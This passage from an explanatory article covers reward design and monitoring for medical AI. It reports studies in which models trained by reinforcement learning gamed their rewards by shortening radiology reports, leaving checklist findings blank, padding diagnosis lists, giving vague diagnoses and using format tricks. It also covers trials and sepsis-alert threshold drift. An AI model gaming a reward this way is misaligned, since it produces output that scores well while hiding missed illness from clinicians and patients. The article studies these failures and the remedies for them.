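| 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 3.85 |

The precision reward is highest when a report lists only the first finding, although such a report omits two real findings on average. A blank report earns an even higher reward if the scoring program gives it full marks for containing no false statements.

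The recall reward has the opposite fault. Extra findings never lower it, so the model earns the most reward by listing all five and every other disease it can name.

F1 is highest when the report lists three findings, but only slightly higher than with four. The 40% finding affects F1 in the same way whether it is an old scar or a collapsed lung. The points reward makes the trade-off explicit. Listing a finding raises the expected score if its probability is above one third, the threshold the formula gives for an exchange rate of 2. Developers could set a rate of 20 for a collapsed lung, and the model would then gain by mentioning one at any probability above 4.8%.

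### Chest X-ray reports that became too short

In December 2025, Gundersen and colleagues showed how much the choice of reward matters by training one chest X-ray model separately on four rewards. One, RadGraph-F1, compares the findings and the relations between them in the model's report with those in a radiologist's report. Two others, BERTScore and GLEU, compare the reports' wording. The fourth, RadCliQ, combines several measures, including RadGraph-F1 and BERTScore.

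The table also includes two measures that were not training rewards on their own. CheXbert F1 compares 14 labels extracted from the two reports. GREEN uses a language model to identify matched findings and clinically significant errors.

| Training reward | Average length (characters) | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, average per label | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
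| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made every measure worse except RadGraph-F1 itself, which rose by only 1.1 points. Training on the other three rewards raised it by 4.9 to 6.8 points. The training reward used a different version of RadGraph-F1 from the one in the table, so the model may have improved more on the version it was trained on.

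F1 includes recall, so it should discourage very short reports. It may have failed here because the version used in training required a fuller match with the radiologist's statements. If most extra sentences don't match, adding them lowers the score.

A shorter report isn't always worse. Training on RadCliQ cut report length by 17% and improved every measure. A very short report can still do well on one part of RadCliQ, but it loses points on the others.

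The pooled CheXbert score depends mostly on common findings, while the average across findings gives rare ones equal weight. Training with RadCliQ as the reward raised the pooled score by 8 points and the average by about 3, so the model probably improved less on rare findings.

### When a blank counts as a clean result

Deciding what a missing finding means is harder than measuring a report's length. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, studied this problem in a system for checking radiology reports. One model analyzes a chest X-ray and fills in a checklist of 12 findings, any of which it may leave blank. A second model, the checker, receives only the checklist and one sentence from a report, such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung). It decides whether the checklist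 supports the sentence.

The first model earned a reward of 1 when the checker's verdict matched the X-ray's label, and 0 otherwise. During training, a program recorded every blank as "absent", and the reward didn't penalise blanks.

To test the system, Vosoughi and colleagues used pairs of X-rays whose labels differed only on the finding in the sentence. The checker should accept the sentence for one X-ray and reject it for the other. They measured discrimination by adding the percentages of correct acceptances and correct rejections, then subtracting 100, so a system that ignores the image scores zero.

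They repeated the training three times with different random seeds. Before training, the model filled in an average of 10.4 of the 12 findings. Afterwards, the three versions averaged 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. The reward therefore allowed the model to omit findings but did not always cause it to. When they tried the same method once on another base model, that model ended up listing a single finding.

On 273 pairs from new patients, discrimination improved by 12.6 percentage points according to a simple rule and by 11.8 according to MedGemma, a medical language model that played no part in training. But the result also depended on how the checker read blanks. Vosoughi and colleagues use "false alarm" to mean that the checker rejected a sentence that agrees with the label, not that it called a healthy person ill. The table shows the changes due to training, in percentage points, when the same saved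 checklists are read in two ways.

| | Blanks left blank | Blanks entered as absent |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, training checker, development patients | +12.0 | +6.9 |
| False alarms, training checker, new patients | +7.2 | +2.0 |
| Discrimination, training checker, development patients | +3.8 | +6.0 |
| Discrimination, MedGemma, development patients | +7.0 | +3.1 |

The second column also lists the findings in a fixed order, but most of the difference seems to come from the findings entered as absent. These entries made the training checker's results look better and MedGemma's look worse, although the first model had read the X-rays in exactly the same way.

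Entering blank checklist items as absent reduced false alarms, but it also let missed findings through. If the label records an effusion, the checklist leaves it blank, and the report says there is none, the checker may accept the report's error. Under this rule, seven of the eight checkers tested accepted between 89.9% and 97.5% of such false statements.

Leaving blanks in the checklist unfilled doesn't solve the problem, because the checkers treated blanks differently. When the checklist didn't mention a finding that was labeled absent, one checker accepted 1% of the correct negative statements and another accepted 97%.

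The labels limit all these results, because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports and no radiologist checked them against the images. A negative statement counts as "wrong" if it contradicts the label, but some of the labels will be wrong.

Even by these labels, the trained model missed many findings. Averaged over findings and runs, it marked a finding as present in 40.4% of the X-rays labelled as having it, up from 28.7%, and in 30.8% of those without it, up from 27.0%. It almost never marked the rarest findings. The model had very little to learn from for collapsed lung, lung lesions and fractures, because only 2% to 4% of the answer groups contained differing rewards, compared with 42% to 48% for lung swelling (oedema) and effusion.

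### Listing everything, or nothing definite

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the faults one would expect from a recall reward. Their model reads a patient's history and a description of a tissue sample, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further tests. After seeing the results, it ranks the diagnoses again. A larger language model judges whether the list contains the correct diagnosis.

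During development, models learned to add rare diseases to every case to raise the chance of a match, and some of their diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. Models also gave diagnoses so vague that the judge accepted them for many different diseases. For example, "malignant lesion" could be accepted for many cancers, but a doctor couldn't tell from it which cancer to treat.

Hua and colleagues responded with a reward that depends on rank. If the right diagnosis is in position i on a list of n, the model earns

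e^(−i/τ) / Σ (from j = 1 to n) of e^(−j/τ).

A higher τ puts more pressure on the model to keep the list short. With τ = 0.8 the pressure is weak, because a correct first answer earns 0.715 on a list of five and 0.713 on a list of ten. With τ = 1.5, the same answer earns 0.505 on a list of five and 0.487 on a list of ten.

| Reward | Average number of diagnoses listed | Right diagnosis on the first list | Right diagnosis ranked first after tests |
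|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| τ = 0.8 before tests, 1.5 after | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

With the hit-or-miss reward, the model listed nearly ten diagnoses, the maximum allowed. Strong pressure to keep the lists short throughout cut their length by about a quarter, but the share of cases in which they included the right diagnosis fell by 5 percentage points. Applying the stronger pressure only after the tests avoided that loss. This makes clinical sense, since a doctor should consider more possibilities before the results arrive than after.

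The ranking rule alone can't stop a model from giving vague answers, because a vague diagnosis in first place still gets the highest reward. Hua and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.3 and gave the judge stricter instructions. The penalty applies when a diagnosis contradicts the facts of the case or basic medical knowledge, or when it fits most of the wrong alternatives the original doctors had considered. The comparison in the table varies only the ranking rule, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

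### Keeping patients stable without making them better

Reinforcement learning can also train systems to recommend treatments. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) trained treatment policies on past records of intensive care patients who had sepsis or were on ventilators or dialysis. Reward functions in this field often combine a large reward for survival with smaller ones for good readings during treatment.

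Small rewards for keeping a patient stable can encourage delay. Suppose a system earns one point for every hour in which a patient's readings are stable. It earns 100 points if it keeps the patient stable but no better for 100 hours, and at most 40 if it gets the patient well enough to leave after 40 hours. Xu and colleagues conclude that standard combined rewards had this effect, keeping patients in a "safe but non-improving state". They inferred this from calculated scores, and no patient received the recommended treatments.

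Their remedy rewards changes in a health score instead of its level. If the score rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the policy receives a total reward of 0.5, however many hours pass. If the score stays at 0.4, the policy receives nothing. They also shrink the score over time, so that early improvement brings a larger reward, and subtract a penalty for heavier treatment.

Removing the reward term for change lowered the researchers' measure of efficient treatment from 0.61 to 0.49 for ventilation and from 0.60 to 0.48 for dialysis. But they had used this measure to choose the reward, so a good result on it was likely. They also estimated each policy's value from the records, using a separate reward written by another language model. For ventilation, the estimate improved from −24.3 under the standard combined reward to −19.0. For dialysis, it changed only from −35.6 to −34.7, and the confidence intervals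 overlap almost completely. The evidence for the remedy is therefore weak for dialysis, and none of the evidence for either treatment comes from patients treated using these policies.

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can look effective because its designers measured only the behaviour they penalised. The table shows separately whether they measured other behaviour and whether anyone compared training with and without the remedy.

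| Remedy | Compared with and without it? | Measured on more than its target? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credit for findings present and absent | Only proposed | No |
| Charge for blanks | Yes | Yes, with no overall gain |
| Penalties for format tricks | Yes | Accuracy on exam questions only |
| Penalty for padding and vague diagnoses | Not separately | Diagnostic accuracy |
| Payment for improvement only | Yes | Mainly on measures used to choose it |
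| Veto on unsafe answers | Not separately | Yes |
| Charge for diagnosing without a work-up | Not separately | Yes |

#### Scoring abnormal findings separately

Most findings are absent in most patients, so a reward that counts correct entries can favor a checklist that marks everything absent, just as accuracy rewards calling everyone healthy. Scoring present and absent findings separately would expose such a checklist.

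Vosoughi and colleagues suggest separate credit of this kind but did not test it as a reward. In their closest experiment, they trained a model directly on the labels, with extra weight for rare findings. In a single run, this improved discrimination by 15.1 points as measured by the simple rule, compared with 9.7 for reinforcement learning. Developers who already have labels for every finding may therefore do better to train on them directly.

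Separate scores still need weights. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, score diagnoses with a formula that states them openly:

s / (α × n + β × m), where α + β = 1.

In this formula, n is the number of diagnoses the model names, m is the number the patient has, and s is the number that match, with partial credit for close answers. Setting α to 1 gives precision, setting β to 1 gives recall, and setting both to 0.5 gives F1. A developer who worries most about missed illness would choose a high β.

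#### Charging for blanks

Vosoughi and colleagues also tried deducting up to a quarter of a point in proportion to the number of blanks. All three retrained models then filled in all 12 findings every time. False alarms rose by 5.5 points less than in the earlier training runs according to the training checker, but by 3.5 points more according to the simple rule. Discrimination did not detectably change. A model can avoid the deduction by filling blanks with guesses, without getting better at reading X-rays.

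This was one of the better tests of a remedy because it changed only the penalty and used checkers that were not used in training. If the test had counted only blanks, the remedy would have appeared completely successful.

#### Penalties for format tricks

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two small language models on multiple-choice medical questions. The models had to reason in a marked block and then give an answer. Some responses stated the answer in that block without any reasoning, and others put the reasoning outside it. The paper's reward gave a point for a correct answer and a penalty for each of these behaviors.

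| Responses using either trick | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, familiar question set | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, new question set | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, familiar question set | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, new question set | 45% | 20% |

The penalties worked for Qwen on both sets, but for Llama only on the familiar one. Bin Tarek and Beheshti detected the tricks with the same rules that determined the penalties, so a model that found a slightly different trick would have appeared to improve. In a survey, people preferred the new Llama's responses to those of the original, untrained Llama, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

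Neither trick involves missed illness. Format rules can even interfere with a model learning to diagnose. In an early version of the checklist system, Vosoughi and colleagues gave no reward for badly formatted checklists. The model learned to produce valid, complete checklists, but the findings it marked as present hardly changed.

#### Vetoes for unsafe answers

When a reward averages scores for several qualities, a dangerous answer can still score well. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge each turn of a simulated consultation on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. Under their weights, a turn with the worst possible safety score and perfect scores for everything else would average 0.68 out of 1. They therefore added a veto, so that any negative safety score sets the turn's reward to −1, and negative scores for reasoning or accuracy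 set it to −0.75.

Removing the whole turn-by-turn reward, including the veto, lowered the model's average score on HealthBench, a broad test of medical conversations, from 36.3 to 32.6. This comparison can't show how much the veto itself contributed.

The veto also covers harmful advice better than missed illness. If the model fails to ask about chest pain, it may lose points for information gathering and completeness, but a low score on either doesn't trigger the veto. The judge was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model from which training started, so it may overlook the same dangers as the trained model.

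#### Charging for a diagnosis without a work-up

Zhan and colleagues trained a model to investigate simulated patients based on published cases of rare disease. It can ask questions, order tests and consult specialists before giving a diagnosis. When a case includes images, the reward for the diagnosis is

diagnostic score × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c),

where c is the share of the imaging records for which the model obtained a specialist's report. With four such records, a correct diagnosis earns 10% of full credit without any reports, 55% with one and 100% with all four. Reports earn nothing if the diagnosis is wrong.

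| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 24.7% | 37.1% |
| Available test findings obtained | 57.1% | 73.2% |
| Work-up turns per case | 10.2 | 17.8 |
| Actions that revealed something new | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Images of the wrong body part caught | 73.3% | 52.6% |
| False alarms on correct images | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The model diagnosed more cases and gathered more evidence. But it used 75% more work-up turns while taking only about 10% more actions that revealed something new, and the formula doesn't penalize unnecessary tests. The main ablation study changed other parts of the training but kept the formula's existing penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from that penalty.

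The last two rows show the same pattern as moving from Tool A to Tool B. The trained model raised fewer false alarms about mismatched images but missed many more real mismatches. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the training examples put too little emphasis on distinguishing kinds of mismatch. They also caution that the models didn't encounter the same images, which makes the comparison less reliable.

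#### Using a second scorer

A scorer kept out of training can reveal reward hacking, though it can't prevent it. When Gundersen and colleagues used RadGraph-F1 as the training reward, the score on GREEN, which was kept out of training, fell from 29.1 to 23.5. GREEN would be less useful for detecting padding, because it tends to give longer reports higher scores.

Developers should check whether a second scorer agrees with experts before relying on it. Hua and colleagues used three language models that had not served as the training judge, and compared them with a human expert on 50 cases. Average agreement was 0.72 for the first list and 0.65 for the final diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bin Tarek and Beheshti had two language models rate reward hacking in 50 answers, and the ratings were almost uncorrelated, so at least one of the models was a poor judge of reward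 hacking.

A second scorer can also have the same flaw as the first. The simple rule in the checklist study was not used in training, but it also counted findings left blank as absent. Vosoughi and colleagues recommend stating how each scorer treats unmentioned findings, and reporting results under more than one convention when the conclusion depends on that choice. Before training, developers can also run the earlier check on every scorer by having it score an empty report, a report that lists every possible disease and one with only vague diagnoses.

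## Checking in trials and in daily use that fewer alarms do not mean more missed disease

A system can pass every test on stored scans and records and still lead to more missed illness in daily use. Doctors may look less carefully at patients it has cleared, or a manager may raise its alarm threshold. Trials can show what happens to patients when doctors work with the system, and routine monitoring can show whether that result lasts.

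### Interval cancers and the MASAI trial

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls their rate a key quality indicator for screening programmes and notes that they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

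A radiologist can reduce false alarms by calling fewer women back for further tests, but this does not reduce interval cancers. If the radiologist overlooks a tumour, the woman may notice a lump a year later, and her diagnosis then counts as an interval cancer. Some interval cancers would occur even with a perfect reader, because the cancer was invisible or had not yet begun at the time of the scan. The interval cancer rate is therefore most useful for comparing similar groups of women.

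The Swedish MASAI trial made such a comparison. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

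Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table also includes group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

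| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, but it did not reduce false alarms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups, from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

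The trial had a non-inferiority design, intended to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so they would accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers, or about 35 extra per 100,000 women at the control group's rate. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed narrowly, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Accepting such a margin in return for less reading work is a value judgement, which the researchers made before they saw the results.

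The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret than the fall in interval cancers, though it looks more impressive. The published rates imply that screening found about 77 more cancers with AI than without, while only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between rounds. The other extra cancers may be tumours that the next screening round would have found or that would never have caused harm. Finding harmless tumours also raises sensitivity. Even if the number of interval cancers had not changed, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78.5%.

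The position paper calls overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Small size is weak evidence against overdiagnosis, since the overdiagnosed thyroid tumours in South Korea were small too. It is more reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

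Interval cancers also take years to count. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the result appeared three years later. By then a newer version of the AI was available, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with the version used in MASAI on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among interval cancers, which radiologists had not found, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers its own radiologists had detected would see a clear improvement, although the update was no better at flagging the cancers radiologists had missed.

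Other proposals for reducing reading need the same check. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans. In that study, sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Only a trial can show how many interval cancers would follow, because radiologists may read differently when the AI has already removed most of the normal scans.

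### Fewer errors, but did patients do better?

General practice has no equivalent of the interval cancer, because patients arrive with hundreds of different problems and many recover whatever the doctor does, so researchers often count clinicians' errors instead. Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, measured both errors and patients' health.

Both studies tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship.

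*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits, comparing visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not. Doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, and treatment errors were 13% less common. The published figures work out to a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

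But the raters saw only the notes, and the tool also changed how clinicians wrote them. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. A fuller note can earn a better rating even if the patient gets the same care. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

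Korom and colleagues found a larger fall in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 rated the notes, 22% rather than 13%. They suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason. A language model had also assessed the notes during the visits, so clinicians may have learned to write what such a model rates highly.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 38% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

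A randomised trial then made patients' health the main outcome, measured as treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

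| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Adults classed as at risk of diabetes | 50% | 54% |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the effect because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group at one clinic.

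With AI, experts again rated the notes more highly, and among 2,000 visits the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. The trial repeated the earlier finding of better records and decisions but did not show that patients did better.

The trial was too small to detect the benefit that the earlier study suggested. If every treatment failure came from a diagnostic error and the tool prevented 16% of them, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting the smaller fall with the same design would take roughly 80,000 patients, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or none.

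Fourteen days is also a short time to detect missed illness. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinician who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within two weeks.

The lower share of patients classed as at risk of diabetes could mean that clinicians using the tool missed some at-risk patients. Agweyu and colleagues suggest instead that the tool had moved some patients from "at risk" to "already diabetic". The trial recorded 32 diabetes diagnoses with the tool and 33 without, which gives that explanation little support, though these counts may leave out people who already knew they had the disease. The difference in at-risk patients may also be due to chance, because it was one of many secondary comparisons and the researchers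 did not adjust for their number.

Patient outcomes can mislead as well. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that tried to minimise how many patients went elsewhere could therefore succeed by prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

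### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Hundreds of hospitals used the first version before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

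University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's tool, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. One reason was that the developers had labeled sepsis in the training data as starting when clinicians responded to it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed.

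In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a review of studies up to August 2025 that put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested first-generation models. Studies of the second version have found better results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found that it had AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 and outperformed the first version at all four.

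To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases there. The share of visits flagged and the last column below are calculated from their figures.

| | Threshold score | Visits flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Sensitivity if those count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 19% | 13% | 30% | 42% |
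| Oregon | 29 | 15% | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 8% | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The same score means different things in different hospitals. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would get far fewer alerts but detect much less than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. The sensitivity figure leaves these patients out, like the refused cases in the running example. Counting them all as missed is harsh, since doctors may have recognised many of them without help, but a hospital should know that the model does not help with up to 30% of its sepsis patients.

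The count of missed cases also depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system and counted 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases, depending on the definition. Under the broadest definition, the prediction model with a threshold of 9 found 82% of the cases but also flagged 19% of the patients without sepsis.

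That broadest definition, which Wong and colleagues also used, counts patients only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis that nobody recognised or treated is therefore never counted as missed, however many patients the model is tested on.

The number of false alarms also depends on how they are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospital system near Boston. The model gave six false alerts for each true one when judged once per stay, but 24 when its predictions were judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. A hospital could appear to cut its false-alert ratio by three-quarters just by switching from hourly to per-stay counting.

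### How pressure over alerts raises the threshold

Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for the first evaluation of the new version, but each health system chooses its own. Staff complain only about alerts they see, so most of the changes they request would raise the threshold.

Some of those changes are sensible. In early tests at Penda, AI Consult showed red whenever a patient's medical history was incomplete. Penda relaxed the rule because taking full histories would have changed its clinicians' work too much, and because too many alerts might have led them to ignore the serious ones. Such a change could also hide real problems, and the only way to find out how many is to review the suppressed alerts.

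Repeated small changes are harder to notice than one large change. Suppose a hospital buys Tool A, tests 10,000 people each quarter and asks for 20% fewer alerts every time. The assumptions in the table are that the dropped alerts come at random from the middle group, where 8% of people are ill, and that a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms.

| | Alerts | False alarms | Sick people missed | Positive predictive value | Harm |
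|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | 585 | 495 | 10 | 15% | 695 |
| After 1 quarter | 468 | 387 | 19 | 17% | 777 |
| After 2 quarters | 374 | 301 | 27 | 19% | 842 |
| After 3 quarters | 300 | 233 | 33 | 22% | 894 |
| After 4 quarters | 240 | 178 | 38 | 26% | 936 |

Every quarterly report on alerts looks better than the one before. After a year, staff see 59% fewer alerts and a larger share of them are correct, but the tool misses nearly four times as many sick people. A minimum sensitivity of 85%, set in advance, would have ruled out the first cut in alerts, but only if someone was still measuring sensitivity.

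Hospitals can also hide alerts without changing the threshold, and many do so by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of sepsis alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. At Tufts, muting lowered the hour-by-hour AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come at the right time.

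### When one group of patients is missed more often

A system can meet a hospital's sensitivity floor overall while missing far more illness in one group. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested for this in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the models reported "no finding" for patients whose labels recorded disease. The models made this error more often for women, Black patients, patients under 20 and patients insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes.

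Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected in 2022 that the test labels could have the same biases as the training labels, which makes the true size of the gap hard to measure.

The Tufts study gives a more recent example. At a threshold of 25, the Epic model found 62% of sepsis cases overall.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
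| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

The model would meet a 60% sensitivity floor for the hospital as a whole, even though it missed about 35 of the 54 young patients with sepsis. With so few cases, the true sensitivity for this group could be from about 24% to 49%, but even the upper end is well below the floor. Sensitivity varied much less by sex (65% for men and 59% for women) and by race (57% to 63% across groups).

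The model ranked patients more accurately among the young than in the oldest group, as measured by AUROC. But sepsis is much rarer in the young, so fewer of them reach a score of 25, and using that threshold for all ages finds a smaller share of their cases.

Wong and colleagues looked for unequal performance at their four health systems by comparing AUROCs, and found no group whose AUROC was much higher or lower than its sepsis rate would predict. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so this comparison could not have revealed the gap at Tufts.

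A single threshold can still be fair in the sense that it applies the same exchange rate to everyone, provided a given score means the same risk at every age. But the young patients at Tufts had only about 60 false alarms, while the over-69s had about 2,300. The hospital could test a lower threshold for the young and count how many extra alerts it takes to find each additional case. If that number is within its exchange rate, the lower threshold is worth using.

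### What regulators require

Regulators usually want evidence on both missed disease and false alarms before a diagnostic device goes on sale. When the US FDA authorised the eye-screening system IDx-DR in 2018, it created a rule for retinal diagnostic software that requires clinical testing of sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value. The rule does not set a minimum for any of them.

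The rules that apply after a device is sold are less specific about missed illness. The European Union's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products and to choose indicators and thresholds for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer that chose to track only false alarms and complaints would learn little about missed cases.

Some diagnostic software falls outside these rules. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult was beyond its scope. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a regulator is checking how much disease its system misses each month, and needs its own plan to check this.

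### A monthly monitoring plan

A monthly report can prevent much of the trouble by printing every figure about alarms or workload beside a figure about missed illness.

| Alarms and workload | Missed illness |
|---|---|
| Alerts and false alarms | Sick people found, and missed cases per person audited |
| Specificity | Sensitivity over the past 12 months, with its confidence interval |
| Alerts muted or filtered out | Real events in a random sample of those alerts |
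| Cases the system declined to judge | How many of those patients were ill, and who examined them |
| Staff time saved | Late diagnoses, interval cancers and deaths, as they become known |

The report should also state the current threshold, the definition of the disease and whether it counts alerts, patients or visits, since changing any of these can change the figures without changing anyone's care. Once a quarter, it should give sensitivity by age, sex and ethnic group, with the number of sick people in each group so that readers can judge how reliable the figures are. Estimating sensitivity takes a whole year of data because one month's audit rarely finds enough missed cases.

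#### Who may move the threshold

Neither the team that has to reduce alerts nor the supplier should be able to raise the threshold alone. A panel of patients, the person in charge of the audit and doctors who respond to the alerts can decide instead. It should record the old and new thresholds, the expected change in false alarms and missed cases, and how many extra false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case. If staff are overwhelmed before the panel can meet, a senior doctor could raise the threshold for two weeks, after which it returns to its old value unless the panel agrees to the change.

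Before making a change permanent, the hospital can run the old setting in the background alongside the new one. This is practical with existing software. Penda ran AI Consult for its control group without showing clinicians the output, and the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues kept calculating scores from Epic's first version after switching to the second.

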